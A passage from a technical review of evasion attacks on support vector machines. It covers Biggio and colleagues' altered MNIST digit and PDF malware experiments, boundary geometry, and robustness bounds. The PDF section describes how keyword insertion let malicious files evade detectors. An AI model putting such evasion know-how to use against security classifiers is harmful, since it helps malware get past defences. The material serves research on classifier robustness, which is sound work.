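With the RBF kernel, a support vector at distance r from the image contributes a term to the gradient of g whose size is proportional to 2γr exp(−γr²). This is greatest at r = 1/√(2γ) and then falls off very quickly. With γ = 1, the peak is at r ≈ 0.7, and at r = 3 the term is over a thousand times smaller. Scaling the gradient to length 1 keeps the steps equally long even that far from the support vectors, but each step barely lowers g, so a correct stopping rule ends the attack.

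Biggio and colleagues point out that the method works on any classifier with a differentiable discriminant function g, not just SVMs, and they also derive the gradient for a small neural network. Earlier evasion methods covered only linear classifiers and classifiers for which one of the two classes forms a convex region.

### The altered 3

For the digit experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM with C = 1 on 100 randomly chosen MNIST images. They then attacked a 3 that the SVM classified correctly, using perfect knowledge of the classifier and keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.

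The total change could not exceed 5000 grey levels, an L1 size of 5000/255 ≈ 19.6 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Each iteration changed the image by 10 grey levels, so 500 iterations reached the limit. Over 784 pixels, the limit averages about 6.4 grey levels per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. It is 2.5% of the 199,920 grey levels needed to turn an entirely black image white.

The average change per pixel is small, but an L1 budget does not limit the change to any one pixel. The same 5000 grey levels could completely erase or fill in about 20 pixels, enough for a stroke 2 pixels wide and 10 pixels long in a picture 28 pixels high. The L2 size of the change could be anywhere from 0.7, if it is perfectly even, to about 4.4, if it is concentrated in as few pixels as possible. Biggio and colleagues do not say where theirs fell within that range. As written, the algorithm changes each pixel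 in proportion to its weight until the pixel reaches its limit.

They show three images for each run: the original 3, the first image that the SVM classified as a 7, and the image after 500 iterations. With λ = 0, g dropped quickly, and the SVM reliably classified the altered images as 7s, though they had only "a weak resemblance" to one. With λ = 10, g fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. (The caption in the 2013 paper gives λ = 0 for both runs at one point, and the 2014 chapter corrects it.)

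Even with λ = 0, the altered image bore some resemblance to a 7 because of the linear SVM's gradient, w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. This is a weighted sum of 3s minus a weighted sum of 7s, and SVM training requires the coefficients of the two classes to have the same total. Up to a scale factor, w is therefore a weighted average 3 minus a weighted average 7, so moving against w subtracts a little of the average 3 and adds a little of the average 7. Where the two averages have equal amounts of ink, the weight is zero and the attack leaves the pixel alone, however important it is to a person looking for a 7. Nothing in the attack requires the result to form a connected stroke, either.

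The mimicry term, by contrast, compares the current image with actual 7s, so it also removes parts of this 3 that those 7s lack and adds parts they have. The image therefore has to change more for the same drop in g.

### Blind spots

Both runs started from the same 3, had the same budget and ended on the side of the boundary that the SVM labels 7. That side must therefore contain some images that partly look like 7s and others that hardly do. This is unavoidable for a linear SVM, because it gives every image on one side of a flat boundary the same label, no matter how far the image is from any 7 in the training set.

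Biggio and colleagues call a region a "blind spot" if real data are rare there but the classifier labels it "legitimate". Blind spots can remain after training because, as Biggio and Roli point out, the label of an empty region hardly affects the training loss. If the classifier enclosed the 7s tightly, an attacker would have to imitate a 7. Biggio and colleagues therefore suggest penalising blind spots during training or adding attack images to the training set, although they expect a tighter boundary to also reject more legitimate inputs.

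The two digits fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it. Biggio and colleagues do not report how dense the training data were around either final image. With only 100 training images in a space of 784 dimensions, most new 3s and 7s are also far from any training point, and a linear SVM may still classify them correctly. A lack of nearby data therefore does not produce an error by itself, but it lets the boundary fall in places the attack can exploit. The images fit equally well with a simpler explanation, in which small changes to many pixels add up in w·x, whether or not the final image lies in an unusual region.

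### Success rates on PDF files

The 2013 paper reports success rates only for malware. Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files and represented each file by its counts of about 100 keywords, such as those that mark embedded objects. They randomly split the files into training and test halves five times and averaged the results. Removing an object from a PDF may break the file, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 in total. Since keyword counts are whole numbers, each step of the attack changes the count that best matches the gradient's direction instead of moving along the gradient itself.

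They set each classifier's threshold so that it raised a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files, then measured how many malicious files went undetected. With 5 to 10 added keywords, malicious files almost always evaded the linear SVM, whatever the value of C. The attack kept adding the keyword with the largest useful weight, usually /Linearized, until its count reached the maximum of 100, then moved to the next. RBF SVMs were harder to evade, but they also missed more malicious files as the number of added keywords grew. Attacks using a surrogate classifier trained on 100 files worked nearly as well as attacks with perfect knowledge of the target classifier.

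The effect of mimicry depended on the kernel. It made attacks on the linear SVM less successful, as the digit experiment suggested it would, because it diverted them from a direct path that already worked. Against an RBF SVM with C = 1 and γ = 1 and an attacker with perfect knowledge, it raised the success rate significantly. Some attacks that followed g alone had stopped in local minima without crossing the boundary, and the pull towards harmless files moved them out of those minima. These results are better evidence about sparsely populated regions than the two digits because they compare success rates over many files. They also show that such regions can hinder the attacker. Part of the RBF SVM's apparent robustness came from attacks getting stuck. The small neural networks in the same test looked even more robust, but mimicry made them much easier to evade too.

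These rates don't apply to digits. A PDF attacker adds keywords to a file and leaves its malicious code in place, so the file is almost certainly still malicious. The digit attack could erase parts of the 3 itself, so it is less certain that the altered image is still a 3.

### Repetitions by the same group

Biggio and colleagues repeated the digit example in their 2014 chapter with the same settings. The example also became the showcase for AdversariaLib, a free software library that anyone can use to rerun the attack. The library's SourceForge page (*AdversariaLib*, 2013) lists a registration date of 1 August 2013, some weeks before the Prague conference. Corona, Biggio and Maiorca (2016), in *AdversariaLib*, describe a script, main_mnist.m, that trains a linear SVM on 3s and 7s and then alters a 3. They write that the altered 3s evade the classifier "without resembling a 7 at all", a stronger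 claim than the "weak resemblance" of 2013. Both descriptions are the researchers' own impressions of a few pictures. The repetitions make it easy to check that the attack works, but they come from the people who invented it and don't add a count of how often it succeeds.

Later accounts from the group differ on which kernel the SVM used. Biggio's slides attribute the digit pictures to an RBF SVM, and Biggio and Roli write that the 2013 paper reported the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms. The paper itself, the 2014 chapter and the library's description all specify a linear SVM. The SVM was almost certainly linear, since these three sources describe the experiment in detail and the 2013 and 2014 texts give a value for C but not for γ, which an RBF SVM would need. If so, the altered 3 is no evidence about curved boundaries, and the 2013 evidence against RBF SVMs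 comes only from the PDF files.

### How far one digit goes

A single altered 3 is enough to disprove the claim that an SVM must recognise something like a 7 in an image before it outputs "7". Biggio and colleagues needed little more than this from the digit experiment, since they used the PDF test to measure how well the attack worked.

The counterexample applies to one particular SVM, which was trained on only 100 images. Biggio and colleagues do not report its accuracy on unaltered digits. For comparison, in *Evasion and Poisoning Attacks on MNIST dataset*, a tutorial for the group's later software library, SecML, a linear SVM with C = 10 classifies 93.60% of its test digits correctly before any attack. Biggio and colleagues also don't say how they picked the 3 or how many others they tried, so it may have been typical, or it may have been close to the decision boundary from the start.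 Measuring how often the attack succeeds would require testing many digits, and comparing kernels or values of C would require repeating that test for each one.

The paper doesn't give a figure for how much change the SVM tolerated. The attack had changed the image by 19.6 in L1 size by the end of the run, but the label flipped earlier, at a point the paper shows only in a picture. This 3 was therefore less than 19.6 from the boundary in L1 distance. The SVM would look considerably more fragile if that distance were 2 than if it were 15.

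The pictures also don't establish whether the altered digit is still a 3. Biggio and colleagues judged how much it looked like a 7, but an image that doesn't look like a 7 may not look like a 3 either. They did not ask anyone to identify the altered digits, so whether the λ = 0 image counts as an adversarial example depends on what each reader of the paper sees in it. For the λ = 10 image, even a reader's judgment may not settle the question, because a mixture of a 3 and a 7 may have no true class.

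## Why small changes suffice: the geometry of the boundary

The smallest change that makes a linear SVM misclassify a digit can be calculated directly from the weight vector w and the digit's score g(x), without running an attack. The 2013 paper does not report this figure. Researchers disagree about why it tends to be small.

### The smallest change that crosses a flat boundary

Changing an image from x to x + r changes a linear machine's output from g(x) to g(x) + w·r, so the image reaches the boundary when w·r = −g(x). The smallest r that satisfies this equation depends on how size is measured.

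- **L2 size.** The product w·r equals the length of w times the length of r times the cosine of the angle between them. The cheapest r therefore lies along w, and its size is |g(x)|/‖w‖₂. It looks like a faint copy of the weight vector, or of its negative.
- **L∞ size.** If no pixel may change by more than ε, pixel j can shift g by at most ε|wⱼ|, and all the pixels together by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The smallest sufficient ε is |g(x)|/‖w‖₁. Every pixel with a nonzero weight changes by exactly this amount, so the perturbation is a two-tone pattern of slightly lighter and slightly darker pixels.
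- **L1 size.** Each unit of change in pixel j shifts g by |wⱼ|. The best bargain is the pixel with the largest absolute weight, ‖w‖∞, so the whole change goes there. Its size is |g(x)|/‖w‖∞, and it looks like a single dot.

For the two-pixel machine with w = (1, −1), the image (0.8, 0.3) has g = 0.5. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is 0.35 in L2, 0.25 in L∞ and 0.5 in L1. All three formulas leave out the requirement that each pixel stay between 0 and 1.

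Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, use the average L2 distance from the images to the decision boundary, which describes a typical digit better than the margin does.

### An invented digit classifier

In a made-up example with easy arithmetic, a linear machine for 28 × 28 images has 784 weights, each +0.05 or −0.05, and some digit has g(x) = 1.5, well beyond the margin.

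The absolute weights add up to 39.2, so the L∞ answer is 1.5/39.2 ≈ 0.038, or about 10 grey levels per pixel out of 255. The length of w is 0.05 × 28 = 1.4, which gives an L2 answer of 1.07. In L1 the answer is 1.5/0.05 = 30. No single pixel can change by 30 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 30 pixels that each go from one end of the scale to the other will do. (The budget of 19.6 in the 2013 attack would not have been enough against this machine.)

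If every pixel changes by the same 0.038, but a coin toss decides whether it gets lighter or darker, each pixel shifts g by about 0.0019 in one direction or the other, and most of the shifts cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.0019 × √784, or about 0.054. The worst case shifts g by 1.5, which is √784, or 28, times as much. In practice, random changes of this size will never change how this digit is classified, although the worst-case pattern does so with changes of the same size.

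Limits on pixel values force the attack to make larger changes but do not stop it. A black pixel cannot get darker, and most of a digit image is black background. If 80% of the pixels are black and the attack would need to darken half of those, then 40% of the pixels cannot move the required way. Each of the remaining 470 must change by 1.5/(0.05 × 470) ≈ 0.064, or about 16 grey levels, which is two thirds more than without the limits.

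### Random noise against the worst case

A gap like this factor of 28 also arises when the weights are unequal. Fawzi and colleagues proved that for any linear classifier in d dimensions, the random change an image tolerates is larger than the smallest change that flips its label by a factor proportional to √d. They chose the direction of the random change uniformly and counted the change as tolerable if it flipped the label at most 1% of the time.

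Their experiment used 2,000 training and 1,000 test images of 4s and 5s from MNIST, shifted slightly at random and scaled so that each image vector had length 1. The table gives L2 distances averaged over the training images.

| SVM | Test error | Smallest change found | Random change tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 1% | 0.19 | 2.15 |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 2.51 |
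| RBF, width σ² = 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 | not measured |
| RBF, width σ² = 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 | not measured |

For the linear machine, the random change is about 12 times the worst-case one, almost exactly as the theory predicts. A random change of size s shifts an image towards the boundary by an amount with standard deviation s/28, and 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the ratio should be 28/2.33 ≈ 12. The two polynomial machines have similar ratios, 11 and 10, even though their boundaries are curved.

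Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the cases between random noise and an unrestricted attacker. Their attacker can choose the best direction, but only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional pixel space. The smallest perturbation that changes the classification is then about √(d/m) times the unrestricted one. For 784-pixel images, an attacker limited to a random 196-dimensional subspace needs a perturbation about twice as large. With only eight dimensions, the attacker needs one about ten times as large, which is still far smaller than random noise would require.

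The 2016 result extends to curved boundaries if their curvature is small enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. For purely random noise on a 784-pixel image, their condition requires this radius to be at least 3,920 times the image's distance to the boundary. A boundary that closes around a cluster of digits falls far short of this for an image at any ordinary distance from it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the law may still hold for boundaries that fail it, as the polynomial machines suggest.

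All this explains why nobody noticed the problem from noisy scans. It does not explain why the worst-case distance itself is small.

### Is linearity to blame?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the L∞ calculation to argue that neural networks make such errors because they behave too linearly. Researchers had suspected that strong nonlinearity was the cause. If n pixels have weights of average absolute size m, changing each pixel by ε can shift a linear output by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixels while ε stays fixed, so with enough pixels even an invisible change ought to flip the label.

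Their ideal of an invisible change is one below 1/255 per pixel, which is too small for an 8-bit image file to record. In the invented classifier, a change of 1/255 per pixel shifts g by only 0.15, a tenth of what the attack needs. The attack would succeed at that size with about 7,650 pixels of the same weight, provided g(x) stayed at 1.5 as the image grew.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested small changes to every pixel on a logistic regression model that distinguishes 3s from 7s. Like a linear SVM, logistic regression computes w·x + b, but it fits the weights with a different loss. The model misclassified 1.6% of the original digits. It misclassified 99% when every pixel was shifted by 0.25 in the direction that, given the sign of its weight, favored the wrong digit. For a linear model, this is the most damaging perturbation possible within that L∞ limit.

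The experiment proves that a model with a flat boundary can fail almost completely. But it changes pixels by 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, which is far more than the 1/255 between adjacent levels. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the figure by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits. That may well be true, but it is a different argument from the one about changes too small to record.

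They also explain why training cannot make a linear model fully resistant to small changes. For that, g should be nearly constant around each training image and still differ between 3s and 7s. A linear g has the same slope everywhere, so it cannot do both.

This explanation may not carry over to neural networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version tend to lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the adversarial direction crosses more pieces than a random direction. This contradicts the assumption that networks behave linearly along the adversarial direction. The finding doesn't affect linear SVMs, whose g is linear by definition.

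### More pixels, same fragility

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the linear explanation even for linear classifiers. They dispute its assumption that g(x) stays fixed as the number of pixels grows. If the weights keep their typical size, w·x grows along with w·r, and the ratio between them stays the same.

They checked this by training a linear SVM to tell 3s from 7s, once on the usual 28 × 28 images and once on the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200 by interpolation, with a little noise added to both sets. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, they needed an L2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, that is about 42 and 40 grey levels per pixel. The perturbations were therefore just as visible on the large images,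 which had more than 50 times as many pixels.

Another of their classification problems has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 × 100, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, a linear SVM gives the pixels in the left half weights near zero and those in the right half equal weights. The smallest change that switches its classification turns the right half from black to grey and then towards white, which makes the image look like the other class.

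Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples. The black-and-white images refute that claim if it is taken literally. A single harmless case doesn't refute their more cautious statement that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. Either way, their argument omits a factor that determines whether a given linear model is fragile. The enlarged digits also suggest this. Dimension explains the gap between random noise and the worst case, which widens as pixels are added, but it doesn't explain the size of the worst-case change relative to the digit.

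Tanay and Griffin also doubt that the 2014 examples with 3s and 7s are adversarial in any interesting sense. Goodfellow and colleagues thought nobody would recognise that the perturbation had to do with 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin think the weight vector looks like the average 3 minus the average 7, much as one would expect. They disagree partly because of the choice of measure for perturbation size. An L∞ attack keeps only the signs of the weights and changes every pixel by the same amount, which removes most of the resemblance that the L2 attack preserves.

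Their figure of 4.6 is also too large for size alone to guarantee that the digit is still a 3. The 2015 paper by Fawzi and colleagues describes a lecture in which Goodfellow showed that an L2 change of 3.96 can be enough to turn a natural 3 into a natural 7. Whether the digit remains a 3 depends on where the change is made.

### How far apart are the average digits?

Fawzi and colleagues looked for a limit that holds no matter how one trains the classifier. They start with a toy problem in which each image contains one line, and the classifier must tell vertical lines from horizontal ones. Every pixel is brighter by a tiny amount a in the images with vertical lines, and darker by a in the others.

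People would tell the images apart by the orientation of the line. A linear classifier cannot use orientation, because the vertical images add up to the same picture as the horizontal images, apart from the brightness. It can still classify every image correctly by summing the pixels and comparing the total with a threshold. With 2 × 2 images and a = 0.05, an L2 change of 0.1 in overall brightness flips its answer. A quadratic classifier that multiplies pairs of pixels also classifies every image correctly, but it can detect the orientation, and flipping its answer takes a change of 0.71, which visibly breaks up the line.

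The general bound for linear classifiers follows the same logic. For two equally common classes and b = 0, the average distance to the boundary is at most

½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ + 2MR,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average images of the two classes, M is the largest length of any image and R is the error rate. If the average images are close together, every accurate linear classifier is fragile, whatever its training. The error rate appears because a classifier can always buy robustness by being wrong. A machine that answers "3" to everything is impossible to fool into answering "7".

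For the 4s and 5s, half the distance between the class averages is about 0.14, while the average distance from a digit to the nearest training digit of the other class is 0.72. So a linear classifier that made no errors could tolerate a change of at most a fifth of the distance between real digits, and the actual SVM tolerated a ninth. Fawzi and colleagues call a classifier non-robust if it tolerates less than a tenth of that distance, assuming that such small changes don't alter the true class. By their rounded numbers, the linear SVM is slightly too robust to meet that definition.

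For a class of quadratic classifiers, they derived a bound that depends on how the products of pixel pairs differ between the classes. Its main term is 1.4 on the digits, but two images of length 1 without negative pixels can never be more than √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so the bound rules out practically nothing. It allows for robust quadratic classifiers but doesn't show that any exist. The measurements better support their view that flexible classifiers are harder to fool, since the degree-3 polynomial tolerated three times as much change as the linear machine. But the search used to get these figures can miss smaller perturbations when the boundary is curved, so the true distances may be shorter. On the harder task of telling aeroplanes from cars, all five SVMs tolerated changes of only 0.03 to 0.06.

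### A boundary that tilts

Fawzi and colleagues' limit describes the best a linear classifier can do. Tanay and Griffin asked how far an ordinary SVM falls short of that.

Their reference point is the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Its weight vector points straight from one average to the other. An SVM's weight vector w makes some angle δ with this direction. If the SVM's boundary passes midway between the two averages, each average lies at a distance of

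½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ cos δ

from it. At δ = 0 this equals the main term of the bound above. As δ approaches 90°, the distance shrinks to nothing, however far apart the averages are. The average images of the 4s and 5s thus supply one factor and the tilt of the boundary supplies the other. If the classes were about equally common, the rounded figures of 0.08 and 0.14 imply that the linear SVM of Fawzi and colleagues was tilted by at least 50° or so.

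A boundary can tilt this much without losing accuracy. Suppose the two-pixel machine gains a third pixel that is black in every existing image, and g(x) is now the first pixel minus the second plus ten times the third. Those images all keep their outputs and labels. But the distance from (0.8, 0.3, 0) to the boundary drops from 0.35 to 0.05, because an attacker can now change the output through the third pixel.

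Real digits vary at least slightly in most directions, and Tanay and Griffin calculated how tilting the boundary affects such data. Suppose the data form a bell-shaped cloud whose variance in one direction is a millionth of that in another. Tilting the boundary towards the low-variance direction, from 9° to 81°, changes the label of only 0.2% of the images, but it reduces the typical image's distance from the boundary to less than a sixth of what it was.

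Training an SVM would never produce the three-pixel machine above, since the extra weight makes w longer without improving the fit. The boundary tilts when tilting helps fit the training images. Tanay and Griffin showed this by replacing 5% of the images in their black-and-white toy problem with pure noise, which no classifier can label better than by guessing. A soft-margin SVM stayed within 3° of the centroid direction. A hard-margin SVM, which permits no margin violations, tilted to 87° to separate all the training images, including the noise. An almost invisible, grainy perturbation was then enough to flip its classifications. Both SVMs are linear and classify 10,000-pixel images, so neither linearity nor dimension can explain the difference.

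In linear SVMs trained on MNIST 3s and 7s with seven values of C, from 0.00001 to 10, the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the two class averages rose steadily with C, from 4° to 83°. If the boundary stays midway between the averages, this brings the average 3 about eight times closer to it. Some of this tilt was useful, since the test error fell until C reached 0.01. At 0.1 and above, the training error approached zero while the test error rose again. The weight vector then resembled random noise and relied mainly on directions in which the digits hardly vary. It never used directions in which they do not vary at all, because those cannot help fit the training data.

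The usual advice to choose C by test error would have avoided the worst of this, but Tanay and Griffin found that it fails once the pixels are rescaled. When they gave every pixel the same variance before training, a common preparation step, the test error improved to 1.2% and the angle rose to about 86°. The weight vector now depended mostly on a few pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely have ink, so an attacker could change the class without touching the digit. This is perhaps the clearest adversarial example for linear SVMs, since nobody would read a 3 differently because of some specks at the border. With a more drastic rescaling called PCA whitening, perturbations of around 10⁻¹⁸ were enough, but only because of rounding errors in directions that should have had no variance.

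These experiments cover one pair of digits, and the claims about what people would see are Tanay and Griffin's own judgement. Their values of C do not carry over to the 2013 demonstration, because the total penalty for violations grows with the number of training images and the 2013 machine was trained on only 100. The altered 3 in that demonstration looked faintly like a 7, which suggests that the machine's weight vector still pointed partly along the centroid direction.

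They also guessed that similar overfitting explains the adversarial examples of neural networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends this guess and conjectures that training a network on adversarial examples removes the tilt.

If overfitting causes the tilt, more training data should reduce it, but in theory this remedy has limits. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) considered inputs made of bits, like pure black-and-white images, and an attacker who may flip a fixed number of them. She proved that the number of training examples needed for robust learning can grow exponentially with the number of flips allowed, including for linear classifiers. Each additional flip doubles the lower bound, so allowing 20 flips raises it by a factor of about a million. The proof assumes that every combination of bits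 is equally likely, which is far from true of digit images, so the result does not establish how many 3s and 7s would be enough.

### Flat regions and pockets

An SVM with an RBF kernel has no single w in pixel space. Close to a given image, the formulas above can still be used with the gradient ∇g(x) in place of w, which gives an estimated L2 distance to the boundary of |g(x)|/‖∇g(x)‖₂. The estimate's accuracy depends on how far the image is from the support vectors.

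When an image is far from every support vector, each support vector's term in g is close to zero, so g flattens towards b and its gradient approaches zero. As an invented example, take g(x) = 2 exp(−‖x − s‖²) − 1, a single bump of the kind that might occur around an isolated support vector s. This g is positive within a distance of 0.83 from s and negative beyond it. For an image at distance 3 from s, the estimate |g|/‖∇g‖ puts the boundary about 675 away, but it is only 2.17 away. The gradient still points in exactly the right direction, but it is so small that an attacker who relies on its size will conclude that the boundary is out of reach.

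Even the distance between two natural digits can be enough to make a support vector's similarity almost zero. With γ = 1 and pixels between 0 and 1, a support vector at a distance of 3.96, which can separate a natural 3 from a natural 7, has a similarity of roughly 0.00000016. The slope of its term would be steepest at that distance if γ were about 0.03.

The sign of b decides the class of all the empty space, so one class gets what Fawzi and colleagues call "small pockets" around its training images, and the other gets everything else. They left the RBF machines out of their random-noise measurements because an image outside the pockets may tolerate random noise of any size. From the centre of the invented bump, however, every direction leads out of the pocket after a distance of 0.83, so random noise does as much harm as the worst-case perturbation, and the factor of √d between them disappears.

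A flat region could offer protection if the classifier abstained there. Goodfellow and colleagues tested an RBF network, which is built from similar bumps but outputs a confidence for each digit. When they altered every pixel by 0.25, in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient, the network misclassified 55.4% of the digits. But its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. On images of random noise, it never gave any digit more than 50% confidence, while a linear model exceeded that level on 59.8% of the images.

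Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that RBF networks resist adversarial examples, but this holds only if the user takes the confidence into account. An SVM that reports only the sign of g still labels an image "3" or "7" when it is far from all the training data. Rejecting images with g close to zero would not help, because g is close to b in those regions. They add that RBF units generalise poorly and that the deeper RBF networks they tried to train had high training error.

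### A robustness theorem that did not help

By 2013 there was already a theorem according to which SVMs are robust. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, imagined an adversary who shifts the training images, each xᵢ by some δᵢ, with a limit c on the sum of all the L2 sizes. The classifier should minimise its loss under the worst such shifts:

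minimise over w and b the maximum, over all shifts with Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ c, of Σᵢ [1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b)]₊.

As in the work of Globerson and Roweis, [t]₊ is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues proved that, if no flat boundary separates the training images, this problem has the same solutions as

minimise c‖w‖₂ + Σᵢ [1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)]₊.

Minimising the worst-case loss against this adversary gives the soft-margin SVM, except that the penalty is ‖w‖₂ instead of its square, and a suitable choice of C makes up for the difference. The penalty arises because the images are not separable, so at least one of them is always on the wrong side of the boundary. The adversary can use the whole budget to push that image further, which adds c‖w‖₂ to the loss, and no other use of the budget adds more.

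The proof also works for other norms, which pair up as they do in the minimum-perturbation formulas. An L∞ limit on the adversary's perturbation corresponds to a penalty on ‖w‖₁, and an L1 limit corresponds to a penalty on ‖w‖∞.

SVM training already prepares for the worst case, yet the attacks work. This is largely because the theorem's adversary has one budget for all the training images, while an evasion attacker has a separate budget for every digit. For a trained SVM, the shared budget is c = ‖w‖₂/C, which would be 1.4 for the invented classifier if it had been trained with C = 1. A single digit with g = 1.5 needs a change of 1.07 to cross the boundary, so the theorem's adversary could flip only one such digit in the entire training set.

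The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any particular digit keeps its label. It concerns the total loss, and an SVM may trade one flipped label for a good fit elsewhere. Xu and colleagues considered giving each image its own budget, as earlier work on robust classifiers had done, but found this too pessimistic because it lets every image move in the worst direction at once. They note that the standard SVM often does better than such classifiers when the disturbance is like noise rather than adversarial. However, the pessimistic assumption is accurate for an attacker who edits digits one at a time.

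Goodfellow and colleagues later gave the per-image version for logistic regression, which subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from every image's yᵢg(xᵢ) before computing the loss. (Their printed formula misplaces the label and is correct only for the positive class.) An SVM's ordinary penalty is a poor substitute because it controls ‖w‖₂, and two weight vectors with the same ‖w‖₂ can differ in ‖w‖₁ by a factor of up to 28. The invented classifier spreads its weight evenly, which puts its ‖w‖₁ at the high end of that range.

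The theorem also requires that the two classes of training data not be separable. The 2013 machine had 100 training images in 784 dimensions, where a flat boundary can usually separate the classes, so the equivalence need not hold. With an RBF kernel, as Xu and colleagues point out, the training points are always separable in the kernel's space, and the penalty gives only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

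With a kernel, the adversary shifts points in the kernel's space. Xu and colleagues show that robustness there implies some robustness in pixel space, but how much depends on the kernel. For the RBF kernel, a pixel change of L2 size s moves Φ(x) by √(2 − 2 exp(−γs²)), and g can change by at most ‖w‖ times that distance, with ‖w‖ measured in the kernel's space. In the two-pixel RBF machine with γ = 1, this guarantees that the image (0.8, 0.3) keeps its class under any change smaller than 0.31, which is close to the true distance to the boundary, 0.35. With γ = 10, the boundary is in the same place, but the guarantee drops to 0.04.

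## Attacks on many digits: kernels, regularisation and certified bounds

An attacker who can change a digit as much as necessary can always fool a linear SVM, so a success rate means little without a limit on the change. A gradient attack on an SVM with a curved boundary can fail even when large changes are allowed. Han and Rubinstein (2017) measured how often this happens on MNIST and USPS digits in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*. They criticised earlier papers for showing only a handful of altered images or testing only a few settings.

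### Success rates for pairs of digits

Han and Rubinstein trained SVMs on three pairs of MNIST digits (1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 7), taken from a subset of 10,000 training images, and on three pairs from USPS. Their attack follows the gradient of g downhill from a test digit, without a mimicry term, and stops when the label flips. In the first step, the pixel with the steepest slope changes by 5 to 10 grey levels, and this amount grows with the square root of the step number. They counted an attack as successful if the label flipped within 30 steps. More steps would have raised the success rate, but Han and Rubinstein judged that the changes would then be obvious to anyone who checked the images.

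Every attack on a linear SVM succeeded. The average L1 change ranged from 18.4, for turning 1s into 2s with C = 5000, to 39.5, for turning 3s into 4s with C = 1000. Only one of the twelve averages is below the 19.6 that Biggio and colleagues allowed in 2013. These averages overstate how far the digits were from the boundary, because gradient steps change every pixel that has some weight, while the smallest L1 change uses only the pixels with the largest weights. Raising C from 1000 to 5000 reduced the average in all six cases, as one would expect from a narrower margin. (The table gives an accuracy of about 77% for two of the six cases and at least 99% for the rest, without explaining the difference.)

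The SecML tutorial, which anyone can rerun, instead fixes the size of the change. It trains a linear SVM with C = 10 on 100 images of 5s and 9s, then attacks 25 test images with an L2 limit of 2. Accuracy drops from 100% to 20%, so 20 of the images change class. Spread evenly, a change of this size is about 18 grey levels per pixel. It is about half the L2 distance of 3.96 that can separate a natural 3 from a natural 7. With so few images, the true success rate could plausibly be from 60% to just over 90%. According to the tutorial's text, pixels stay between 0 and 1, but the printed code defines these limits without passing them to the attack, so whether they apply depends on the library's default settings.

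RBF machines looked much harder to attack if γ was large enough. These are Han and Rubinstein's figures for 3s and 4s:

| γ | Test accuracy | 3s turned into 4s | 4s turned into 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 0.035 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

C was 10,000 in every row except the last, where it was 10, but they found that C mattered much less than γ. Judging by this table, a defender could choose γ = 0.5 and gain robustness with no trade-off.

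Han and Rubinstein call the drop in success a phase transition. The term fits the attack that turns 1s into 2s, whose success rate fell from 90.1% at γ = 0.1 to 36.3% at γ = 0.125. The decline was more gradual for 3s and 4s. The same pattern appeared on USPS at smaller γ, partly because they scaled its pixels to a range of −1 to 1. This doubles the differences between pixel values and quadruples squared distances, so γ = 0.01 on USPS acts like γ = 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

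Success rates could differ widely between the two directions of an attack. At γ = 0.1, 90.1% of 1s became 2s, but only 11.3% of 2s became 1s. An image that moves far from all the training digits gets its label from b, which would favour one direction. This cannot be the whole explanation, because both directions mostly failed at γ = 0.5. Han and Rubinstein also do not report b.

Han and Rubinstein also repeated the MNIST attacks with tighter limits. The total L1 change had to stay below 39.2, an average of 0.05 per pixel, and no pixel could change by 0.3 or more. Even at γ = 0.01, the attack turned only 34.5% of 3s into 4s and 44.4% of 4s into 3s. At γ = 0.125, the rates were 12.5% and 6.1%. So the smoothest machine had failed every time in the first test partly because the attack could make large changes. Han and Rubinstein still see a phase transition in each case, but the rate for turning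 5s into 7s rose slightly, from 24.2% at γ = 0.05 to 25.7% at γ = 0.1.

### Distances between support vectors

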